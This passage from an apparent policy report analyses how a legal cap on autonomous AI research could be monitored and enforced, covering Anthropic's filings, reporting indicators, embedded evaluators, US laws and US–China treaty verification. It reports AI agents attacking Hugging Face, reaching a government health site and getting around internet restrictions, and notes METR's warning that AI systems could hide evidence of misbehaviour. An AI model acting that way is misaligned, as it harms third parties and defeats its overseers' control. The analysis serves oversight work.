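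Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who use its models for programming, according to an AFP report carried in Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*, though AFP doesn't give the share. Growth depends heavily on existing customers using more. Financial Express reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means these customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. This is consistent with agents letting each employee buy more work, but customers may also have given Claude to more employees.

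Anthropic has already committed to spending money it hopes to earn. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. The amount due in that period is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that the company estimates it may pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without a fixed amount.

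Anthropic would survive a cap next year, because it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and received about $79 billion more from its share sale in November. The cap would be harder to sustain in the long run. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* calculates that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup its spending, and raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is close to saturation. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company returned to an operating loss. A company in this position can withstand a delay of a few months much more easily than a permanent limit on its main product.

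Ordinary shareholders can't force the founders to resist a cap. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company, as a public benefit corporation, must also weigh its investors' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. This gives the founders unusual freedom to accept lower profits. But the company must pay for computing no matter who controls the votes, and customers can leave for a rival at any time.

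### AI-built AI as an advantage and a risk

Anthropic described AI-built AI to investors as a reason to buy its shares. In its October prospectus, it uses the phrase "closing the loop" to mean that each version of Claude helps build the next. Infobae reports that Anthropic calls this one of its greatest structural advantages and credits it with advances that let the company train and run models with fewer resources. Anthropic therefore benefits from lower costs as well as more capable models, because if Claude helps find a cheaper way to run Claude, the company earns more from every customer it already has.

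In its November amendment, Anthropic valued its internal use of Claude at the prices customers pay. In April this value overtook the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares, and it grew more than 250-fold between January and September. The computing presumably costs Anthropic less than customers pay, so these figures overstate the expense. But they show how much of its scarce computing power the company prefers to use rather than sell. In a passage quoted by Business Standard, Anthropic told investors that this use compounds its gains, "continuously accelerating our pace of development and further strengthening our leadership position".

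In the same filings, Anthropic acknowledges the two main worries of people who want a ban. Flaws passed on to later models would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and new models could arrive too quickly to evaluate, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic says its investments in safety will let it manage the risks and get substantially more out of Claude in AI development than it does today. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund "a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

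A prospectus is in some ways better evidence than a blog post, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. The risk of a lawsuit also encourages the company to list every risk it can think of, so the warnings aren't forecasts. The claims of advantage deserve some weight because investors could sue Anthropic for inventing them, but Anthropic introduces them with phrases such as "we believe" and was trying to sell shares.

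Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The Future of Life Institute points to a leaked 2023 presentation in which Anthropic was already telling investors about a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". If Mowshowitz is right, a cap on AI development would be harder for Anthropic to accept than many limits on the agents it sells. It could still compete in other ways if its agents had to ask for more approvals, but it would expect to fall behind on everything if it couldn't automate its research.

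### How voluntary limits have fared

AI companies have loosened some of their self-imposed limits when those limits became inconvenient. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that require progressively stronger precautions. The company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it had set out which capabilities would trigger ASL-4, but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had already replaced the 2023 scheme.

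Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when its new policy dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute adds that Anthropic removed important tripwires for recursive self-improvement. The institute campaigns against Anthropic, but the competitive condition supports its complaint. A promise to pause only with a significant lead offers the least protection in a close race, when companies are most likely to cut corners.

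Yet both leading companies paused some training later that year, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused most other work on its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses delayed both companies while they were competing closely, so commercial pressure doesn't always prevent companies from pausing.

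But the companies were responding to damage that had already happened, and most of the pauses lasted only weeks. An autonomy cap would require them to give up a profitable way of working for years because of a danger that may never materialise. In June, Anthropic said that a slowdown by one company would only change who was ahead, and it asked for a verifiable way for everyone to stop together. When it listed its shares, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He didn't say what would count as safe enough, so an outsider couldn't easily show that he had broken the promise.

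Anthropic also told investors that competition pushes it to keep releasing more capable models, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns AI Could Pose 'Existential Risks to Humanity'*. Mowshowitz took the October prospectus to mean that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait alone. Two weeks may be about as long as a company will wait while its rivals carry on. A binding law would at least stop companies from using their rivals' progress as an excuse.

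### How much value a cap would forgo

How hard businesses would fight a cap depends on what unattended agents are worth to them. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to a summary that MIT Sloan published in September 2026. At the upper figure, each release would take more than twice as much code as before. The extra code may be waiting for review, or it may be code that nobody needed.

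Profits have changed even less visibly. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit had stayed at 37%. This is a crude measure, because a firm whose gain grew from 1% to 10% would count once in both years. It also relies on managers' own reports. Customers who spend nine times as much on Claude as they did a year ago evidently expect it to be worth the money, even if most firms can't yet see a gain in their profits.

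For a cap on all work, these findings suggest a smaller loss than the growth in code implies. Neither number measures how much of the gain depends on leaving agents unattended. If half of the extra releases did, a cap that ended unattended work would reduce the team's output from 130 releases to 115, or by about 12%. That would still be a serious loss across a whole economy, and businesses would have good reason to lobby against the cap.

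The burden would also depend on which approvals the law required. If finished changes are already waiting for reviewers, making a programmer approve every command would use up more of the review time that is already short. Requiring approval only for releases would be much less of a burden, because many customers already check those. The commercial studies therefore give some support to a light cap but very little to a strict one.

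A cap that applied only to AI development would not affect the bank's current work. The programmer could still do her 96 repairs a day, and the bank would lose only the better or cheaper models that AI companies would otherwise have built. The studies of ordinary businesses are little help in estimating the size of that loss. Anthropic's results suggest that it could be large, since METR estimates that the company's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. But Anthropic's code output has grown far more than its results, as it did at the businesses in the study by Demirer and colleagues.

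A cap that banned only fully autonomous development would barely affect AI companies until an agent could complete a research project alone. After that, each required human decision would delay a project that a competitor outside the law could finish sooner. A few companies would bear nearly all of the losses and know exactly what they were losing, while the benefit would be spread among people who might never notice it. The smaller group is usually better organised in such conflicts, so the pressure to weaken the cap would probably be greatest when it first began to restrict companies.

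## What a regulator could observe

If obeying a cap costs companies money, some will be tempted to exceed it, so a regulator would need evidence of how closely people had supervised a company's agents. Suppose the engineer who left an agent and its twenty sub-agents to speed up training code overnight had been legally required to approve each sub-agent before it started. An inspector could check whether she complied by looking for her approvals, but hardly any of the evidence available outside her company would include them.

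### Electricity, chips and cloud bills

Evidence about hardware is the easiest to get from outside. Chip makers know how many chips they have sold, and electricity suppliers know how much power a data centre draws. In a report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP) describes a more precise method called data-centre metering. Devices attached to the existing equipment would record limited data such as power draw, from which an inspector could infer what kind of job the chips were doing. A big training run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, while the load from running finished models rises and falls with demand. No technique for verifying the use of AI chips is mature, including this one, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them.

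A regulator could learn almost nothing about autonomy from even perfect metering of electricity and chip use. When an agent stops to ask for approval, the chips running its model can process other requests. Once an engineer approves with a click, the model does the same calculations it would have done without asking. An agent that asked permission ten times would therefore use almost the same amount of electricity on a job as one that never asked. If a laboratory abolished approvals, its agents would spend less time waiting and its chips might be busier, but hiring more engineers or winning more customers would have the same effect on the chips.

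Cloud providers also have billing records, which can identify customers large enough to be training a frontier model, unless a customer splits the work among several providers. There are no such records for a laboratory that uses its own data centre. Bills reveal little about how closely people supervised the work, because 10,000 hours of chip time could be used by agents left alone for a weekend or by a thousand engineers who watched every step. The value that Anthropic puts on its own use of Claude also doesn't show who was directing the work.

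### Usage logs and the problem of internal deployment

The company that provides a model has more useful records, which can include the time and text of each request, the tools the agent called and the permission settings. Anthropic used records like these to work out how long Claude Code runs before a person steps in. An inspector could look for long runs without human input, or for work that continues at the same rate through nights and weekends.

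But a provider can't always tell whether a person or a program sent a message. If a customer's software answers "approved" to every request, the log may look like one from an attentive programmer. And if a customer runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, on its own computers, the developer has no log.

Internal deployment is the hardest case to observe because the provider and the customer are the same company. When a bank's agent misbehaves, the bank and the model's developer both have records, and a cloud company may too. But a laboratory that uses an unreleased model to help build the next one may hold all the records itself, and outsiders may not know the model exists.

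Testing a model before its release doesn't make up for this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model exposed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access to the model, wrote new tests and began to monitor whole runs. It found the failures by using the model, which nobody outside the company could have done.

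### Records and witnesses inside the company

Software companies keep a history of every change to their shared code, usually with the time and the names of the author and the approver. If a rule required a person to approve each merge, this history would be nearly ideal evidence of compliance, and a program could check thousands of merges in minutes. The history doesn't show whether the approver read the change, or who chose the experiment it was for. It also omits experimental code that researchers never merge.

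*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report, proposes tracking the share of code changes and experiments that agents complete. That would cover more of the research than the share of code that AI writes, but neither measure would show who directed the work.

An agent's activity record is the fullest evidence, because it can list every command the agent ran, the result and any approval it received. In the overnight example, the record would show whether the engineer had approved the twenty sub-agents. But these records can take a long time to read. METR's August report on the Hugging Face breach described about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One person spending a minute on each would need about 29 working weeks to read them.

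The three outside investigators had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

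Checking compliance with a cap should be easier than working out why a swarm of agents attacked a company. An ordinary program could flag any training run that an agent had started without an approval on file. But it would need complete records, and METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of their misbehaviour. METR wants companies to protect the tools that record agents' activity as carefully as their most critical security systems. Its staff have spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and, with a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research, another three weeks attacking OpenAI's. They found several new vulnerabilities each time.

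Employees know things that logs don't record, such as whether a manager who approved forty runs in one afternoon had looked at any of them. But they can't describe a run that nobody supervised, and they may misremember others or be afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals may have made potential witnesses more cautious.

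### How long OpenAI took to notice two breaches

OpenAI was slow to discover what its own agents had done, even though it had the best access to their records. The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July.

The delay was much longer in Australia. On 18 June OpenAI's agents gained access to a government website connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this only in August, at least six weeks later and possibly more than ten. There may be many more cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". That number is an allegation in a lawsuit, so it is weaker evidence than the two dated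 cases.

In both breaches, an outside organisation could have noticed the intrusion. An agent that designs part of the next model without permission would be using the company's own computers, so nobody outside would have any damage to report, and the work could go unnoticed for even longer. But with a cap, companies would know in advance what to look for. If a company wanted to find violations, a nightly check for unapproved training runs might catch one by the next morning.

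### What companies could report

A regulator that can't watch the work directly could require companies to report on it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far AI has automated AI research, how fast that research is progressing and whether people can still oversee it. Companies hold most of the data for these indicators. The table lists the seven most relevant to an autonomy cap.

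| Indicator | What a company would report | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Permission lists | Which actions agents may take, and what human approval each needs | Staff may grant exceptions easily or approve without looking |
| Researchers' time | How long they spend on research, directing AI and reviewing its work | Time spent doesn't show how carefully they worked |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | How AI influenced decisions such as launching a training run, and who checked it | Staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations |
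| Defects in AI's work | The share of outputs with faults, sorted by how people reviewed them | Existing checks may miss faults that are typical of AI |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Successful attempts may never come to light |
| Use of computing power | The division among training, experiments, internal use and customers | Companies may classify the same work differently |
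| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of all research spending | Larger training runs also raise it |

A laboratory's capital share can rise without any change in how autonomously its coding agents work. Suppose a laboratory spends $4 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on staff and everything else, which gives it a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its computing budget to train a bigger model, the share rises to about 89%, although people may be supervising the agents exactly as before.

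Permission lists come closest to what a cap would regulate, but they describe a company's rules, not its practice. Chan and colleagues recommend using the indicators together for reasons like this. If the list required a person to review every training run, and time records showed that reviewers had spent a total of 20 minutes on 60 runs, an inspector would know that each run had received an average of 20 seconds of review.

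Much of this information is commercially sensitive. For example, how a company divides its computing power reveals its resources and strategy. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with figures combined for the whole industry. Lawmakers could see from combined figures how quickly automation was spreading, but not which company had broken a cap.

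Companies would also collect most of the data themselves, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Outside organisations could check some of the figures or run the staff surveys. A harder problem is that the most important change might barely affect the indicators. If people only chose the direction of the research, handing that last task to AI might greatly accelerate progress.

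IFP proposes a longer list of disclosures, including how often people review or step in on each type of task, and how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. But it wants companies to share these figures voluntarily, and would limit legal disclosure requirements to information about managing risk. A regulator enforcing a cap could hardly rely on voluntary disclosure, and would need, at a minimum, each company's permission list, a dated record of who approved every listed action, and an account of any exceptions.

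### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An embedded evaluator could check such a report, for example by picking twenty long agent runs at random, comparing their activity records with the permission list, and asking the engineers what they had read before they approved anything. She would need the original records, the code that sets permissions, and the freedom to talk to any employee she chose. METR's standard, as quoted in Mother Jones, is access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions.

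Anthropic has come fairly close to this with one evaluator. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR may say publicly that it disagrees with them. Redactions can still matter a great deal, as they did in METR's assessment of how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research.

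Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

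OpenAI has done less to keep its promise. In September Sam Altman, its chief executive, pledged "employee-like access" for evaluators. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a limited task:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert human control, including during internal use.
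- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI calls this a first phase and says it expects to deepen the relationships. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that outsiders currently can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

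Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential to the pilot. The right is valuable because it at least lets readers know where the evidence is incomplete.

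In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. None examines how closely people supervise AI development either, although Apollo may see some of the relevant records. If a cap became law now, METR's staff at Anthropic might be able to say whether the company was complying. The assessors at OpenAI would probably need new agreements first.

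Both companies also decide who may inspect them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people who said that, as recently as 5 October, the companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve whole reports. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. But a bank can't choose its regulator or negotiate what the inspectors may publish. IFP proposes letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation place its own staff inside AI companies, which would be closer to the banking model.

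### What the law lets officials see

Current laws give officials some information about the risks inside AI companies but do not require any company to report how autonomously its agents work.

| Law | What it gives officials | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2026, power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and impose fines | Mostly not, because it covers models on the European market |
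| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, summaries of risk assessments and reports of critical incidents | Yes, for catastrophic risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Yes, through the frameworks |
| Illinois's audit requirement, from 2028 | Audits of frontier developers | Only as far as the audits cover it |

The European Commission has the strongest powers on this list, but they are a poor fit for self-improvement because they would mostly apply only once a model was on the European market. By the time the Commission could ask how the company had developed the model, the model might already have helped to build another.

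California's SB 53 comes closer, because it requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A company could comply by describing its safeguards in general terms, without reporting how many runs went unsupervised. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. According to IFP, this could cover an employee who reasonably believes that automated research creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. If the protection extended to breaches of an autonomy cap, the cap might make it safer for employees to report unsupervised runs.

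IFP concludes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face breach. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, so agents can break into another company without meeting it. A month of unsupervised research without incident would almost certainly not require disclosure either.

Two bills in Congress would fill part of the gap. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers would also have to report critical incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved. A short deadline is of limited use if it starts when the company discovers an incident. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have owed no report on the Australian case until August.

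The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, addresses self-improvement more directly. It would require companies to report internal models that have shown they can substantially accelerate or automate AI research "when unprompted". If the final text keeps those words, a company might not have to report a model that did the same research at an engineer's request.

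## What enforcement would take, at home and between rival powers

Enforcing a cap on autonomy means stopping forbidden work early as well as punishing it afterwards. If an inspector finds that agents worked unsupervised last night, the government can order the company not to use the results, but researchers can't forget a better training method once they have read it. How well prevention and punishment work depends on whether the law applies to companies that sell coding agents, laboratories that develop AI, or cloud providers that rent out computers.

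### Limits built into the product

A law could make Claude Code, Codex and Cursor stop after four hours, run no more than ten agents at once and offer no automatic approval. Vendors would only have to change their harnesses, and an inspector could check the limits by buying a subscription and trying to exceed them. Customers would bear most of the burden. For example, the bank programmer who could handle 96 repairs a day without approvals would go back to handling 32.

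A customer could still build an unattended agent. AI companies sell direct access to their models as well as finished agents, so a competent programmer could write a harness without the limits and leave it running all night. To close this gap, the law would have to cover everyone who writes a harness, or make vendors cut off customers whose requests look unattended. But a bank's customer-service chatbot also sends requests all night, and a customer could spread the work over several accounts to avoid detection.

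AI laboratories would escape a product limit most easily, because they own the models and can write their own internal tools. The limit would slow the bank's payroll repairs but barely affect AI self-improvement, which is the reverse of what supporters of a narrow ban want.

### A licence for laboratories

A licence for internal AI research automation would directly affect only a few companies. A licensed company could use agents to develop AI as long as a person approved certain listed actions and the company kept complete activity records that inspectors could read. Khanna's bill would license the training and deployment of models, so Congress would probably have to add internal research explicitly.

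The review need not be expensive. If a laboratory took 200 listed actions a week and each needed an hour of careful reading, it would need five full-time engineers to review them. The delay could cost more than the review, especially once agents could finish whole projects alone. The bank would pay nothing directly.

Customers who build their own harnesses also complicate enforcement. A start-up with 20 employees could rent a model from a licensed laboratory and leave it to design a new one, even if the laboratory supervised its own agents perfectly. The law could instead require a licence from anyone who uses agents for AI development above a certain amount of computing power, whoever made the model. But a threshold low enough to cover small experiments, which may suffice to find a better algorithm, would also cover university departments.

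### Checks by cloud providers

Cloud providers could identify their large customers, ask whether they were developing AI and refuse those without a licence. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in January 2024. The checks would require little beyond paperwork, but if providers also had to inspect what customers were running, they would see trade secrets. Google, for example, would be examining the work of Anthropic, which is both its customer and its competitor.

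A cloud provider can switch off a customer's machines within minutes, but it can't tell whether a person approved an agent's work. It is therefore more useful for carrying out a stop order than for detecting a violation. It would have no control over laboratories with their own data centres or customers who rented computers abroad.

| Where the cap applies | Who must comply | Who pays most | What escapes |
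|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Vendors of coding agents | Ordinary customers | Custom harnesses and laboratories' internal tools |
| Laboratory | Licensed AI developers | Those developers | Unlicensed firms that use a licensed firm's model |
| Cloud provider | Companies that rent out computing | Providers and their largest customers | Private data centres, foreign clouds and split workloads |

The laboratory licence fits a narrow ban best, with cloud providers as a backstop against unlicensed firms. Neither would cover someone who runs a freely downloadable model on her own hardware. Export controls on chips limit how much of this can happen abroad, but they don't require anyone there to supervise an agent.

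### Comparing the sanctions

| Measure | Likely speed | What someone has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a licence | Immediate, since the work can't lawfully start | The applicant shows that it meets the conditions |
| Suspending a licence | Weeks or months, or days in an emergency | The agency shows a breach, usually as more likely than not |
| Stop order | Hours or days | The agency shows enough evidence of danger or a breach to act before a full hearing |
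| Civil liability | Often years | The victim shows carelessness, harm and a causal link between them |
| Criminal penalty | Often years | The prosecutor proves every part of the offence beyond reasonable doubt |

American agencies can act quickly when they have clear authority. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after its second fatal crash. Federal law normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to correct a problem before suspending the licence, with exceptions for wilful breaches and public safety. An AI agency could use the same exceptions, but it would have no crash as evidence of danger. Even if it acted within three days, the overnight run could already have finished nine times.

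Civil liability would be a poor way to enforce limits on self-improvement. If agents built a successor that worked well, nobody would have been harmed, so nobody could sue. If the successor later attacked a hospital, the hospital would have to show that a supervisor would have caught the fault, and the company could mount a good defence by citing the experiments on human oversight. A fixed fine for each day of unsupervised work avoids both problems because it doesn't require a victim.

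Criminal law is slow even when the evidence is good. American regulators publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015 of programming cars to cheat on emissions tests, and the company pleaded guilty in March 2017. AI companies could produce several generations of models in eighteen months. The Sanders–Casar bill's prison terms of up to 20 years, or the penalties in Khanna's bill for disabling safeguards, would therefore have to work mainly as deterrents. Prison terms might deter engineers, who have much more to lose from prison than their employers have from a fine.

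### Proving that nobody approved

A prosecutor can prove that a training run exceeded a compute threshold with a few measurements. For example, 10,000 H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days at 40% of full speed, just over the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. The company could argue that the chips ran at 35%, which would put the total below the threshold. But the dispute would be over one number, which power records and the company's own logs would help settle.

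To prove that no person approved a run, the prosecutor has to rule out every way someone could have approved it. The engineer might have agreed to it in a phone call, over lunch or in a general instruction the week before, and both she and her employer would have a reason to say she had. An empty approval log proves little unless every approval had to be recorded in it.

Legislators can avoid this by making it an offence not to have the record. European lorries carry tachographs that record driving and rest times, so an inspector can fine a driver for what the record shows without proving that he was tired. A cap could similarly forbid starting any listed action without a signed approval. American courts generally won't let a legislature make defendants disprove part of a crime, but here the prosecutor would still have to prove the whole offence, including that the approval was missing.

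A company might add an approval record afterwards. To prevent this, it could send the regulator a cryptographic hash of each approval as soon as someone gives it. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the string. The hash would reveal almost nothing about the research, but an inspector who later saw the approval could use the hash to check that it was the original.

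The laboratory's computers could also block any listed action that lacks a valid signature. Someone who wanted to run the agents without one would have to tamper with this lock, which is easier to prove than inattention and harder to excuse. Hashes and locks would not show that a person had understood what she signed, or even that she had signed it herself instead of leaving her security key plugged in.

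### Inspecting a rival's laboratories

A national cap would be easier to defend if the other leading country had one too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They think the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. Their proposed agreement therefore starts with those two governments and depends on each being able to verify the other's compliance without trusting it.

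In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) cites the American and Soviet nuclear treaties, the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, to show that governments have accepted comparable limits before. He concedes that the match is poor. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies develop AI. More powerful AI is also more useful as well as more dangerous, and many people don't yet regard it as dangerous at all. The AI industry is also far larger. Scher puts the market for the ozone-damaging chemicals at around $10 billion and Nvidia's stock-market value at $4 trillion. These figures aren't directly comparable, but they give an idea of the size of the industry a treaty would have to restrict.

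The physical part of the plan is the most convincing. An H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much as a town and is hard to hide. Scher thinks, tentatively, that about three factories make the essential part of nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips as they left the factories. For suspected secret sites, he would copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which let one country demand that inspectors visit a site in another.

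Challenge inspections would work less well for records of human approval than for chemical weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive to let them inside the site. Chemical traces may survive that long, but someone can delete a log in seconds. No country demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, partly because accusing another government is a serious diplomatic step. Governments would probably consider a missing signature in a laboratory too minor to justify that step.

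Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to know what the chips are doing. Scher describes three early-stage methods:

- Chips could report their own workloads. But the state being checked owns the chips and might alter them, and he doesn't think current chips are secure enough.
- Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange updates constantly, whereas chips running a finished model need little contact with other groups.
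- A laboratory could declare its computations and let inspectors repeat a small sample elsewhere to see whether the results match.

Sampling can be surprisingly powerful. If a fraction *f* of the declared computations are false and inspectors repeat *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

$$P=1-(1-f)^n$$

If 1% of the declarations are false, inspectors who repeat 300 of the declared computations, chosen at random, have a 95% chance of finding at least one false declaration. This assumes that they have a full list of the chips, since a computation on a hidden chip would never be in the sample.

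None of these methods can verify that people are in charge. An agent designing its successor alone is a finished model in use, so limits on connections would not stop it until it needed a large training run. Rerunning a sample could confirm that a particular model produced the commands in its activity record, but not that a person had approved them. The treaty's closest provision is its ban on certain research, and Scher calls checking that ban one of the plan's weak points.

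Inspectors could learn more from approval records, permission settings and interviews, but these would also reveal what the laboratory was working on. Under the START treaties, nuclear inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the design. Hashes might similarly let a rival count approvals and check their dates without reading them. But somebody would have to read the work to find out whether an approval meant anything. Anthropic doesn't let even METR see its model architecture, and the US government would be much less willing to show it to inspectors from China.

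Under an agreement, rivals could therefore verify the size of each other's training runs far better than the supervision of each other's agents. The difference also matters for punishment. Scher's options for dealing with a country that breaks the treaty range from sanctions to destroying its AI infrastructure. A government might conceivably justify such measures with proof of a huge secret data centre, but not with a suspicion that people in a declared one were approving agents' work without reading it.

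### Agents that would refuse to break a treaty

Another idea is to build the limit into the agents. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the legal research institute LawAI, proposes agents that follow their users' instructions except where doing so would breach a particular treaty. If the treaty required a person to approve every large training run, an agent told to start one without approval would refuse. The article suggests that such treaties could restrict very fast automated AI research, among other things. Governments might then need less intrusive inspections, because each would have some assurance about how the other's agents would behave.

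Agents would have to interpret the treaty as well as obey it. If a researcher has approved "up to twenty sub-agents" and one crashes, the main agent would have to decide whether a replacement counts as the twenty-first. The article considers having agents apply the ordinary international rules on interpreting treaties, or giving each treaty its own rules and a body to settle disputes. It also argues that the law should treat what an agent does as the act of the state that deployed it, so that a government couldn't blame the software for a breach.

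The article's case depends on people being able to solve the technical, legal and political problems. It covers only agents that states deploy, and sets aside the "admittedly critical" question of private ones. That is a very large omission for a ban on self-improvement, because private companies run the leading American laboratories. A government could presumably require companies to use treaty-following agents, but a rival government would still need to know that the companies complied.

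Relying on agents to refuse prohibited work brings back much of the inspection problem, because a laboratory could show inspectors an obedient model and secretly use a retrained copy. Even an obedient agent could accept a false message saying that a person had approved a training run. The proposal also relies on agents to follow a rule meant to guard against agents that don't do what people intend. It would be most useful as an extra safeguard in a laboratory that wanted to comply, where an agent's refusal might stop a careless engineer.

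### The US–China dialogue

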